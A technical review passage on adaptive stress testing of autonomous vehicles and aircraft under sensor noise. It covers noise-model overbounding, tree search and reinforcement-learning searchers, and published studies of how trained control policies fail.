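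### Can a noise model stand for a safety specification?

Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper bound that any deployed sensor must meet, instead of fitting its formulas to a real sensor. They argue that real sensor errors have complex, skewed distributions that are expensive to measure and specific to the hardware. Using a bound means that the tester needs no sensor data and that the failures found relate to a safety specification instead of one device. A sensor that meets the specification adds errors no larger than the model's, so the truck should be at least as safe as the tests suggest.

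"No larger" needs a precise meaning, because a Gaussian has no largest error. Navigation engineers use a condition called overbounding. In its basic form, the bound must assign at least as much probability as the real distribution does to errors beyond any chosen size on each side of zero. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this form. If both distributions are symmetric with a single peak, the condition still holds when independent errors are added. A bound on the error of each satellite signal therefore gives a bound on the error in position.

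Satellite errors are often skewed or biased, though, and large errors can be more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Engineers can cover them with a wider Gaussian or with a pair of Gaussians shifted to either side, but either choice makes the bound more pessimistic.

Even a valid bound on sensor error is weak evidence of safety unless smaller errors are safer. They are safer for the toy vehicle, because its safe noise sequences form a symmetric band around zero, and shrinking Gaussian noise always puts more probability inside such a band. With a neural network policy, smaller errors are not guaranteed to be safer. For example, a policy might steer right when it observes an obstacle left of centre, steer left when it observes one right of centre, and drive on when it observes one straight ahead. If an obstacle is straight ahead, this policy hits it when the observation is exact, but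 an error of 20 cm to either side would make it swerve.

Some evidence of this comes from a published driving planner that was not trained by reinforcement learning. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), switching to perception that uses more compute in every state lowered the planner's safety loss by 9.8% overall, but raised it in 44% of the states where the loss changed. The size of the effect may not carry over to closed-loop driving.

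Correlation is the more serious problem for the specification argument. García Crespillo and colleagues point out that ordinary overbounding applies to estimates made from a single moment and ignores correlation over time. For linear systems, they use a stronger condition, which requires the bound to give every weighted sum of the errors across all time steps at least as much variance as the real noise does.

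Independent noise satisfies that condition for a persistent bias only if it is much wider than the bias. Over ten steps, independent errors add up to ten times the variance of one error, while a repeated bias adds up to 100 times its own variance. The independent noise must therefore have √10, or about 3.2, times the standard deviation of the bias. With noise that wide, the toy vehicle fails 14% of the time, slightly more than the 12% under the bias.

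Warner and colleagues' model scores each step's error separately, so a sensor could meet the specification at every step and still be far more dangerous than the model implies. At 50 m, the model's lengthwise standard deviation of 2 m would cover a bias lasting ten steps only if the bias had a standard deviation of at most 0.63 m. For a bias lasting 100 steps, the limit is 0.2 m.

A collision found under the specification shows that the planner can crash with errors the specification allows, although some of those errors may be very unlikely, but a low failure rate does not show that a compliant sensor is safe. Warner and colleagues say that the accuracy of the noise model limits how far the failures they found generalize, and that they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.

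A better specification would also limit how long errors may last. If an error's time constant is known only to lie between 10 and 100 seconds, García Crespillo and colleagues show that a Gauss-Markov process with a time constant of 32 seconds and 3.2 times the variance is a valid bound, while assuming the longest time constant does not give one. Their proof covers linear estimators such as the Kalman filter, so it can bound the error in a neural network's input but not the effect of that error on the network's output.

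### Persistent errors in closed loop

Training on noisy observations can teach a policy to rely less on an unreliable sensor. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, tested whether such training also protects against persistent errors. The policies controlled a simulated robot arm in two tasks, assembling a nut and moving a can. They learned by imitating 200 human demonstrations per task, not by reinforcement learning. During training, Malili added independent Gaussian noise to the object's observed position.

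The policies did learn to discount the noisy reading. The human demonstrators had steered towards the object, so the arm's own position also indicated where the object was. With s as the standard deviation of the noise and V as the error variance of this second clue, a policy gave the reading a weight of about:

V / (V + s²)

For one type of policy on the nut task, the clue was accurate to about 6.5 mm. With 12 mm of noise, the formula gives a weight of 0.23, which matches the measured value. In a test on recorded states, a 10 mm offset would therefore appear to shift the policy's estimate of the object's position by only 2.3 mm.

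This protection failed when the policies controlled the arm themselves. If every reading places the object 10 mm too far left, the policy starts moving the arm left, and the arm's position is soon consistent with the false reading. Until the gripper touches the object, the policy receives the same inputs as if the object really were 10 mm further left.

Malili added persistent offsets of 10 mm to test this. Of the 15 policies that were competent enough and had learned enough discounting for a clear test, eight followed the offset fully and seven followed it partly, so none kept its full protection. Malili had predicted that all 15 would follow it fully. All the noise was synthetic, and each configuration had only two training runs.

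The study is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning and has only one of the three features, observation noise. But its main argument does not depend on how the policy learned. Any policy that receives the same inputs in two situations will respond the same way to both, so it can't correct an offset that looks exactly like a displaced object. A policy with another source of information, such as a second camera, might detect the error.

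### Fitting a noise model to data

To fit a noise model, engineers record what the system perceived and the true state at the same moments, then subtract one from the other. Piazzoni and colleagues describe the next step as regression, which means learning how the difference depends on distance, direction, type of object, light and weather, and how it changes over time. *EMPERROR* (2024) uses a generative neural network to imitate a real object detector's errors, then searches for errors that make an imitation-trained driving planner collide. The errors that caused collisions were about as large overall as the detector's own, or smaller.

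The amount of data needed depends on how long errors last. The three drone flights that Kaufmann and colleagues measured give many readings of fast noise, but only three examples of any error that stays constant for a whole flight. Large errors are just as hard to measure because they are rare. The taxiing failures that Julian and colleagues found needed errors of three to four standard deviations, and a Gaussian error exceeds four standard deviations only about once in 16,000 readings. Estimates of how likely such failures are therefore often depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, with little data to support it.

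Engineers can also check the noise model after deployment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines a safety proof under unbiased Gaussian noise with a statistical test of whether new data still fit the proof's assumptions. In its experiments, the mismatch was a constant offset.

Some mistakes in the noise model affect the ranking of failures more than others. If the true noise is independent and Gaussian but has half the assumed standard deviation, every failure's penalty is four times as high and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the model is wrong about how long sensor errors persist, how common large errors are, or how accurate two sensors are relative to each other.

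A tester can check how much the ranking of failures depends on the noise model by scoring the same failures under several models. This doesn't require running the simulator again, because whether a recorded noise sequence causes a crash depends on the errors in it, not on their probability. A failure that ranks high under all the models is a safer priority for repair than one that ranks high under only one. But rescoring cannot recover failures that the search never tried because the original model assigned them too low a probability.

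## How does the search work without looking inside the policy?

A searcher for adaptive stress testing chooses some errors, runs the episode, and uses the resulting score to choose better errors next time. It doesn't use the policy's weights. The failures it finds depend on both the noise model and how it chooses errors.

### The simulator interface

The searcher controls the simulator through a few functions. Lee and colleagues use three:

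- Initialize returns the simulator to its starting state.
- Step takes the searcher's choice for the next time step, advances the simulation, and returns the probability density of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.
- IsTerminal returns "true" once the episode has ended in failure or run out of time.

Julian and colleagues put the failure check in a fourth function, but the loop is the same.

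With observation noise, one call to Step runs the whole noisy loop once, including the policy and any filter.

Step must also be repeatable. Many deep reinforcement learning policies sample their actions from a distribution, so the tester has to fix the random numbers used to sample them or make the policy always take its average action.

Several open-source packages provide the searchers, but the tester must write these functions. AST Toolbox, a Python package, wraps a simulator in the standard format for reinforcement learning environments, so existing training code can act as the searcher (AST Toolbox, *Usage*). *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) offers tree search, two deep reinforcement learning methods, and plain random search as a baseline. Engineers have used it to find likely failures in a commercial flight management system during development. AdaStress (Lipkis and Agogino) supports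 both simulators that expose their random variables and those that accept only a random seed.

### Simulator states and random seeds

If the simulator exposes its state, the searcher can choose each error according to where the drone is and how it is moving. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms then apply directly. For observation noise, the state should contain everything that affects what happens next, including the filter's current estimate and any memory in the policy, because two drones in the same place can respond differently to the same error if one drone's filter is already wrong.

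Many simulators hide part of their state, as the ACAS X prototype did. Lee and colleagues therefore let the searcher choose only the random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. At each step, the simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the probability model. The same seeds in the same order always produce the same episode, so the list of seeds so far identifies the current state even though the searcher cannot observe it. To return to that state, the searcher restarts the simulator and replays the list.

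Seeds are easy to set up, but they give the searcher only crude control. Seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated errors, so the searcher cannot make a promising error slightly larger. One seed also sets every random quantity at that step, so the searcher cannot keep a useful position error while removing a useless velocity error. Moss suggests using seeds when the simulator is complex or the tester cannot access the probability distributions, and sampling directly when finer control is needed.

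### Tree search with continuous noise

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial noise sequences. The root is the empty sequence, and each branch adds one seed and therefore one error. Every node stores its number of visits, N. For each seed tried there, it also stores the number of tries, n, and the average score of the rest of the episode, Q. One pass of Lee and colleagues' version works like this:

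1. Start at the root. If the node has fewer than k × N^α seeds, draw a new one at random. Otherwise, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c × √(log N / n).
2. Step the simulator with that seed, and repeat until the sequence is one that the tree does not yet contain. Add it as a new node.
3. Finish the episode with random seeds.
4. Update N, n and Q along the path. If the episode has the best score so far, save its whole seed sequence.

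The limit in the first step is called progressive widening. Errors are continuous, so a new draw almost never repeats an old one. Without the limit, the search would try a new error at every visit and never learn which errors tend to lead to failure. If k and α are both 0.5, a node has about 5 seeds after 100 visits and about 50 after 10,000.

The square-root term is a bonus that favours seeds with few tries. Suppose a node has 100 visits and c is 100. A seed that averages −30 over 50 tries gets a bonus of 30, while a seed that averages −40 over two tries gets a bonus of 152. The search takes the second seed, because two tries are weak evidence that it is worse.

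Random testing finds a failure only when all the unlucky errors occur in the same episode, which for the toy vehicle happens about once in 300,000 attempts. A tree search can find one useful error, keep it, and then look for the next. Even the largest error in the toy vehicle's likeliest failure, 2.16 standard deviations in the right direction, turns up about once in 65 draws. This advantage shrinks in long episodes. In an episode of 1,500 steps, the tree would probably cover only the beginning, and random seeds would fill in the rest.

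### A neural network as the searcher

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. At each step, the network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, q, and the program draws the next error from it. The score still uses the error's likelihood under the noise model, p. A half-trained network may therefore often produce errors that are very rare under p, and training should shift it toward more likely ones.

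After a batch of episodes, the program changes the searcher's weights in the direction given by:

average of A(t) × gradient of log q(noise(t))

The advantage, A(t), measures how much better the rest of the episode scored than episodes usually score from that point. The update makes errors with a positive advantage more likely under q and those with a negative advantage less likely. The gradient is taken only with respect to the searcher's own weights, so the update needs no derivative of the simulator or the tested policy, and black-box access is enough.

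The common algorithms differ mainly in how they make this update. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how far q can move in one update, because one large change can ruin a searcher. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also discourages large changes, but uses a simpler calculation that clips or penalizes them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses steps from earlier episodes, which helps when the simulator is slow. It also rewards the searcher for keeping its choices random. In a stress test, that reward competes with the likelihood score, so testers using SAC should rank failures by their log densities alone.

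A learned searcher doesn't have to observe the simulator's state. In their 2019 paper, Koren and Kochenderfer used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and gave it only its previous disturbance and the starting conditions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* also uses a recurrent searcher, because its ship simulator exposes only part of its state. That searcher steers other ships towards the tested one and adds no observation noise.

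### Two learned agents

When the tested policy also comes from deep reinforcement learning, the simulation contains two trained networks:

| | Tested policy | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Observations with errors added | The true state, or its own past errors |
| Output | Controls, such as thrust or steering | The next error |
| Rewarded for | Doing the task | Causing a likely failure |
| Weights during the test | Fixed | Change after every batch |

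The tested policy is just part of the searcher's environment. If developers retrain the policy, that environment changes, and the searcher may need more training too. In the maritime study, the searcher could be made effective against a different version of the collision-avoidance system.

In most published adaptive stress testing, as in the trucking study, only the searcher comes from reinforcement learning.

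### Tree search and a learned searcher at a crosswalk

The crosswalk study by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues is another example. They trained the searcher with TRPO and tested a driver controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. They adapted the formula to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The study used observation noise and an approximate likelihood score, but the tested policy was not trained by deep reinforcement learning.

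The car approached a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour. The searcher set six numbers for each pedestrian at every step, two each for acceleration, position error and velocity error. A simple tracking filter processed the measurements before they reached the driver, so the test covered the filter too.

The table gives the number of calls to Step and the score of the collision found, where zero is the best possible score. Distances are from the centre of the car's lane.

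| Scenario | Tree search, calls | Tree search, score | Learned searcher, calls | Learned searcher, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The learned searcher needed less than 1% as many calls as tree search in the first and third scenarios, as Koren, Alsaif and colleagues conclude, but 43% as many in the second. The counts for tree search are also inflated, because they are the average number of calls before one run found a collision, multiplied by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without that factor, tree search needed about 6 times as many calls as the learned searcher in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the third, but in the second the learned searcher needed about 43 times as many as tree search.

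The two searchers also differed in what they could observe and control. The learned searcher received the relative positions and velocities and could adjust each disturbance separately, while the tree search could only choose seeds. With two pedestrians, each seed controlled both, so the tree search could not hold one still while steering the other. It also could not set the sensor noise to zero. Rescoring its collisions without sensor noise gives −71, −15 and −104, which is closer to the learned searcher's results but still worse. The study is good evidence that fine control over the disturbances helps, but weaker evidence that a neural network searches better than tree search.

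The score of −1.7 came from a collision with almost no disturbance. The driver ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it little time to brake. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues suggest extending its sensing beyond the kerb. They blame the pedestrian for the collisions in the other two scenarios, so the designer had nothing to fix there.

### Searching without a distance term

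These searches relied on a distance term, but some failures have no good distance measure. Without one, the searcher learns only from the likelihood score until it finds its first failure. That score is highest when the searcher adds no noise, so training can lead it away from failures.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that other researchers had developed for video games with very rare rewards. Go-Explore keeps a pool of "cells", each stored with a sequence of disturbances that leads to it. In every episode, the algorithm picks a cell, replays its sequence, and continues with random disturbances. It favours cells with high estimated scores and cells it has rarely used. It adds any new cell to the pool, and if it finds a better sequence to an existing cell, it replaces the stored one.

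In the video games, a cell stood for a group of similar game states. To preserve black-box access, Koren and Kochenderfer defined a cell by the step number and the latest disturbance, rounded. They tested the same kind of rule-based driver in three versions of the crosswalk, with noise on the pedestrian's measured position and velocity. Each searcher ran for 100 iterations.

| Version | Distance term | Steps | Tree search | Learned searcher | Go-explore |
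|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 of 0.1 s | Collision | Collision (likeliest) | Collision |
| Medium | No | 50 of 0.1 s | Collision (likeliest) | Nothing | Collision |
| Hard | No | 100 of 0.05 s | Nothing | Nothing | Collision |

Go-explore's advantage was in finding failures on harder problems, since another searcher found a likelier failure whenever the problem was easier. Its cells may also suit observation noise poorly. In the toy vehicle, five positive errors in a row fall into the same cell as five errors that alternate in sign and end on a positive one. The first sequence pushes the vehicle much further, but without a distance term nothing in the algorithm favors it.

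### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

Accurate simulators are often too slow for the many thousands of steps a search needs. The backward algorithm starts from a failure that a search has found in a faster simulator. It replays most of that failure in the accurate simulator and trains a new searcher on the last few steps, where a failure should be close. It then moves the starting point back, a few steps at a time, until the searcher can cause a failure from the beginning. The resulting failure can differ from the original because the searcher's choices are partly random and it keeps whatever scores better.

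Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer tested this on the crosswalk, again with a rule-based driver. Their version moves back four steps after each success. If it moves back five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejects the original failure as an artifact of the low-fidelity simulator. The table shows how many steps each search took to find a failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Steps in the cheap simulator | Direct search in the accurate one | Backward algorithm, new searcher | Backward algorithm, searcher from the cheap simulator |
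|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| State rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracking filter | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The backward algorithm used far fewer accurate steps than the direct search in every case, and the failures it found scored better. But the total number of steps often went up. Without the tracking filter, for example, the fastest version saved 42,050 accurate steps but added 112,000 less accurate ones, which reduces total compute only if a less accurate step takes less than about three-eighths of the compute of an accurate one.

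The laser scanner case had the largest saving, but it is weak evidence that a failure made mostly of observation errors would carry over to the accurate simulator. The two simulators represented sensor noise differently, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer kept only the pedestrian's movements from the original failure and set the noise to zero.

The researchers also ran the method on DriveSim, NVIDIA's commercial driving simulator. After 265,450 steps that required little compute, it found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

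The backward algorithm can also improve a failure within one simulator. Koren and Kochenderfer applied it to every failure in their go-explore study, and all the scores rose. The algorithm used batches ten times as large as those in the original searches, so extra computation probably explains some of the gain.

### Predicting failures from the training log

A learned model can replace many of the simulator runs. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a "world model" on a policy's training log to predict the next observation, the policy's next action and whether the episode will end in failure. The tester can use the model to predict how an episode would go from a new starting configuration, and then run only the most promising candidates in the simulator.

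The three tested policies were trained with deep reinforcement learning. One parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one drives from camera images. With 50 simulator runs each, the best DreamTest searches found on average 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 failures that were not in the training log. The best alternatives based on other prediction models found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference on the humanoid was not statistically significant.

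DreamTest searches task configurations, such as parking layouts, starting poses and road shapes. It adds no observation noise and does not score failures by likelihood, so it has one of the three features. A world model could in principle serve as a low-compute simulator in a search over noise. But DreamTest's model learns the policy's actions from ordinary training episodes, which may contain few examples of how the policy responds to wrong observations.

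### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure is very weak evidence of safety. Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening approaches the best sequence as the number of passes grows without limit, but a tester always stops after a finite number. Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need many samples and that its training procedures are sometimes brittle.

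Several searches in the crosswalk studies missed failures. In the go-explore study, the medium and hard versions covered the same five seconds from the same starting position, but the hard version halved the time step. Tree search found collisions in the medium version and none in the hard version. In their 2019 study, Koren and Kochenderfer ran several searchers from the same 32 starting conditions. Tree search found collisions from 21 of them and a recurrent network from 30, so tree search missed a collision from at least nine. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also reported that a searcher loaded from the simulator that needed less compute sometimes found nothing, although a new searcher succeeded. They suspect the loaded searcher's choices had already become too uniform for it to explore.

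When no failures are found, random testing is more informative than directed search because it still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as the 2,000 trucking episodes did. The same number of directed episodes gives no such limit, because the searcher did not draw its errors from the noise model.

Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures, which estimate how much of the space a search has explored. Long episodes have too many possible noise sequences to cover. Even with only two possible values for each error, a full Swift episode would have 2^13,500 sequences. Covering the system's states is more practical, but many states may be unreachable, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean the search was poor. One remedy is to stop the search when more episodes barely increase coverage.

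A tester can also check the searcher by running it on a policy with a known flaw. If the searcher misses that flaw within the planned budget, finding no failures in the real policy is very weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the flaw, the tester has some reason to trust the searcher on similar failures, though not on ones that need a longer or more unusual sequence of errors.

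## Which failure patterns have been found in trained policies?

The crosswalk and trucking searches tested drivers that follow hand-written rules. There is much less evidence on how trained neural networks fail when their observations are slightly wrong. The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 minimum-noise search for the smallest sensor error that makes a policy fail. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) looked for likely failures of a simulated lunar lander and a pendulum. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a motorway driving policy, and *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei) tested a policy that keeps aircraft apart. The taxiing study by Julian and colleagues also provides some evidence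 of how its network failed.

| Study and task | How the tested policy was trained | What the searcher changed | Likelihood scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-noise search: pole balancing, lunar landing, formation flight | Deep reinforcement learning | Observations | No: it minimizes the largest error |
| Minimum-noise search: collision avoidance | Imitation of a lookup table | Observations | No: it minimizes the largest error |
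| Delecki and colleagues: lunar landing | Imitation of a table computed by value iteration | Observations | Yes |
| Delecki and colleagues: pendulum | Deep reinforcement learning | Torque on the pendulum | Yes |
| Du and Driggs-Campbell: motorway driving | Deep reinforcement learning | The eight nearest vehicles | No: states that people marked as dangerous |
| Julian and colleagues: aircraft taxiing | Supervised learning from labelled images | Camera images | Yes |
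| Guo and colleagues: aircraft separation | Deep reinforcement learning | Speeds of other aircraft, speed limits | No: distance only |

None of these studies has all three features. Delecki and colleagues come closest, but they split the features between two experiments. Their pendulum policy comes from deep reinforcement learning but receives exact observations. In the lander experiment the observations are noisy, but the policy copies a table.

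Other closely related studies do not test trained policies. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) adds likelihood-scored observation noise to three conventional controllers: a driver at an intersection, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. The driver tested in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) follows the Intelligent Driver Model.

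Studies of trained policies usually do not use a search scored by likelihood. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs deep reinforcement learning policies through 10,000 episodes at each noise setting, but draws the noise at random. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a searcher against a landing policy, but the searcher changes the forces on the lander and does not account for likelihood.

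### How the minimum-noise search works

The minimum-noise search applies to policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as "push left" and "push right". It builds a tree in which each node is a state of the system and each branch is an action. For each branch, it calculates the smallest observation error that would make the policy choose that action. The action the policy would choose anyway needs no error.

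The calculation uses a neural network verification tool. Given an observation and a maximum error size, the tool either proves that no error within that limit produces the chosen action or returns one that does. The search repeats this with larger and smaller limits until it finds the threshold to within 0.01% of the input's range.

The search ranks each path by its largest single error, so a path that needs errors of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% is ranked at 0.5%. It always extends the path whose largest error is smallest, so the first path to reach a failure has the smallest largest error of any path that does. This proves that smaller errors cannot cause a failure from that start within the tested number of steps. However, the search needs the network's weights, a small set of actions and short episodes.

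Its score also differs from a likelihood. A path with one 0.5% error and a path with fifteen such errors get the same score, although fifteen independent errors would be far less likely than one.

### Pole balancing, lunar landing and formation flight

The minimum-noise study tested three deep reinforcement learning policies. Two perform standard benchmark tasks. In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and in Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land between two flags. In the third task, a "wingman" aircraft has to join a lead aircraft in formation without colliding with it.

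The Cart Pole policy failed mostly towards one side. The smallest observation errors that caused failure tended to push the cart to the right and tip the pole anticlockwise. The physics of the task is symmetric, so this bias most likely comes from training. The pole and cart also moved faster than in runs without observation noise.

The Lunar Lander policy crashed from many starting states without any added noise, so the researchers excluded those states. In some of the remaining crashes, the lander hit the ground faster than it did without noise. Other trained policies also fail without noise. In *CORE-RL*, a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal exceeded its safety limit in 10.6% of 10,000 noise-free episodes. A tester should therefore run every starting state without noise first, or they may blame the added noise for failures that would have happened without it.

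It took larger errors to make the formation policy fail. Even from the least robust start, the errors had to reach 7.1% of the input ranges, or just under 100 feet of position error. The study's general statement that errors under 1% are enough for failure therefore doesn't hold for this task. The wingman was safest when it started almost directly behind the lead aircraft, probably because it could then avoid a collision without turning sharply.

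None of the failures in the study came from a single noisy step, partly because of the setup. An error of any size can change only one action, and one wrong push rarely topples a pole. The search might also miss a failure that needs only one error if a path with several smaller errors exists. Most Cart Pole and Lunar Lander failures needed errors in fewer than half of the steps, while most formation failures needed them in more than three-quarters.

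The largest error tended to come shortly before the failure in Cart Pole, but often at the start in Lunar Lander and formation flight. The search uses the smallest error that forces each wrong action, so the largest error comes at the step where the policy was hardest to mislead, which isn't necessarily where errors did the most damage. In Cart Pole, the pole was already tipping by then, and the correct push was presumably obvious. In the other two tasks, smaller errors were often enough after the first wrong action.

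"Early" is also relative in Lunar Lander, because the tests began near the landing pad and lasted at most 30 steps. Cart Pole episodes had a limit of 15 steps, which is 0.3 seconds at the benchmark's usual speed. In a longer episode, smaller errors might build up more slowly and still cause a failure, so the measured thresholds could be too high for normal operation.

The formation failures only partly carried over to the original policy, which sets its rudder and throttle continuously. The search needs a finite list of actions, so the researchers had trained a version with four settings for each control. When they replayed the observation errors against the continuous policy, the aircraft came close to each other but never collided. The failures therefore depend partly on the particular trained network and its coarse controls.

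### The collision-avoidance network

The fourth network in the minimum-noise study is based on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It learned to imitate a lookup table of turn advisories, so its failures are not evidence about reinforcement learning. They may still be typical of neural networks that choose among a few actions.

Collisions can start from many positions but end in far fewer, so the researchers ran this search backward in time, from a collision to a safe earlier state. The smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63% of the input ranges. With errors under 1%, no sampled collision began with one aircraft chasing the other. Most collisions needed errors at more than three-quarters of the steps. The network's weaknesses differed between left and right.

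The network was most sensitive to errors in the bearing of the other aircraft, meaning the direction to that aircraft. When only the bearing was wrong, an error of about 5°, or 1.4% of the bearing's range, was enough to cause a collision. When the bearing was exact, the errors in distance and heading had to be much larger to cause one.

That ranking depends on measuring each error as a percentage of its input's range. A likelihood score would instead compare each error with the actual sensor's accuracy. If the bearing sensor had a standard deviation of 0.1°, a 5° error would be 50 standard deviations, and a failure caused by an error in the distance measurement might be far more likely. The study shows which input the network responds to most, but not which sensor is most likely to cause a collision.

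### A lunar lander with a Kalman filter

The lander that Delecki and colleagues tested differs from the benchmark Lunar Lander. They first used approximate value iteration to solve a simplified version of the task with a limited number of states and perfect observations. This method repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each state is until it produces a table of the best actions. They then trained a neural network to copy the table.

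The lander measures its rotation rate, horizontal speed and height above the ground, each with independent Gaussian noise. The search adds errors to these measurements before a Kalman filter uses them to estimate the full state, and the policy acts on that estimate. A landing faster than 6 metres per second counts as a failure.

Delecki and colleagues sampled failures in proportion to their likelihood instead of searching only for the most likely one. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves step by step through the space of noise sequences and tends to stay where failures are likely. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each error would affect the landing speed. A single run can get stuck in one failure mode, so they did 30 runs from different starting points. About 16% of the resulting samples were hard landings, compared with 0.003% for random sampling.

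They found several isolated failure modes but describe only the likeliest in words. It unfolds in three stages:

1. Early in the descent, the errors are relatively small.
2. A small negative error in the height measurement makes the lander appear slightly closer to the ground than it is.
3. A larger positive error then makes it appear too high, so the policy does not increase thrust at the critical moment.

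The change of sign may matter because the lander doesn't measure its vertical speed, so the filter has to estimate it partly from changes in height. A height error that goes from negative to positive makes the descent look slower than it is. The policy would then receive a height estimate that is too high and a descent speed that is too low, and either error is a reason to brake less. Delecki and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the sequence they describe.

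If this explanation is correct, a constant height error would be a poor substitute for this test, because once the filter had settled, the error would shift the estimated height but leave the estimated speed roughly correct. A tester who skipped the filter and added noise directly to the policy's input could also miss the failure, unless the added errors in height and speed were correlated in the right way.

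The policy's training limits what the result can show about deep reinforcement learning. The table came from a version of the task with perfect observations, so the network did not learn to allow for wrong estimates. A policy trained on the filter's output might brake earlier to leave a safety margin.

The method also needs a differentiable simulator, so that gradients can be calculated through the physics, the filter and the policy. Many simulators and compiled controllers, including the ACAS X prototype that Lee and colleagues tested, don't allow this. The method is therefore not black-box, although it uses the same kind of likelihood score as adaptive stress testing.

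### A pendulum policy with a weak side

Delecki and colleagues trained their pendulum policy with deep reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimization for a million steps on a network with two layers of 32 nodes. The policy applies a torque to keep the pendulum upright, and the search adds random external torque, typically about a twentieth of the policy's maximum. The pendulum fails once it leans more than about 29° from vertical, because the motor can no longer overcome gravity.

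The pendulum fell more easily to one side. Failures on this weaker side had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −28.1 on the other. That difference would make the density of a typical failure about 44,000 times higher on the weaker side. The true gap could be smaller or larger, because the failures had different lengths and raw densities are not comparable between lengths. Falls to the weaker side were also more direct, while in some falls to the stronger side the pendulum paused before going over.

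This experiment suggests that training can produce a lopsided policy for a symmetric task, as in Cart Pole. It doesn't show how the policy responds to wrong observations, because the torque moves the pendulum itself.

### Searches that move other traffic

Du and Driggs-Campbell tested a driving policy trained as a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The policy drives on a simulated three-lane motorway and is rewarded for driving fast without crashing. It observes the exact positions and speeds of the five nearest vehicles. The searcher controls the eight nearest vehicles, each of which can change lane left or right, keep going, accelerate or brake, so there are about 390,000 combinations of actions at every step.

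The researchers dropped the likelihood score because they had no good probability model for these manoeuvres. Drivers react to each other, so treating their choices as independent would be wrong, and a choice such as "change lane left" has no natural distance from the average. The researchers rewarded the searcher for passing through "critical states" on the way to a collision.

They first defined a state as critical if the policy values its best action much more than its average action. This definition includes some safe states and misses some dangerous ones. A car with vehicles ahead and on both sides has one clearly best action, to keep its speed, but may be safe. Just before an unavoidable crash, all actions look equally bad, so the state doesn't count as critical.

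For the second definition, people labelled recorded states as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. When the network is uncertain, the searcher's reward gives less weight to its prediction and more to a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead.

The searches found that the policy followed other cars too closely at high speed and that it changed lanes without leaving enough space, which sometimes forced another car to brake hard. When the searcher used the human labels, it found crashes with more of this behaviour. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe states rose from 21% to 32%, as measured by a separate set of formulas for safe driving distances.

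That increase is expected because the search rewards dangerous states, but the safe-distance formulas provide a check that doesn't use the human labels. The descriptions of the two habits are based on one example crash from each version of the search. Without a likelihood score, the results don't show how often ordinary traffic would produce these crashes. A policy that leaves small gaps probably also tolerates only small errors in its distance measurements, but the study didn't test that.

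Guo and colleagues moved further away from likelihood scoring. They tested a policy, also trained by deep reinforcement learning, that tells aircraft to speed up or slow down so that they stay apart. Each simulated episode has 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. The searcher controls the speed of one, two or five of them. Its reward depends only on distance and is highest when one of its aircraft comes within 3 nautical miles of another, with no penalty for abrupt speed changes that a pilot would be unlikely to make.

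The table shows how many aircraft per episode came into conflict, on average over 200 episodes.

| Aircraft that the searcher controls | Trained searcher | Random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

The trained searcher was clearly better than random speed changes when one or two aircraft ignored the separation system, but hardly better when five did. Five such aircraft apparently cause so many conflicts by chance that a directed search adds little.

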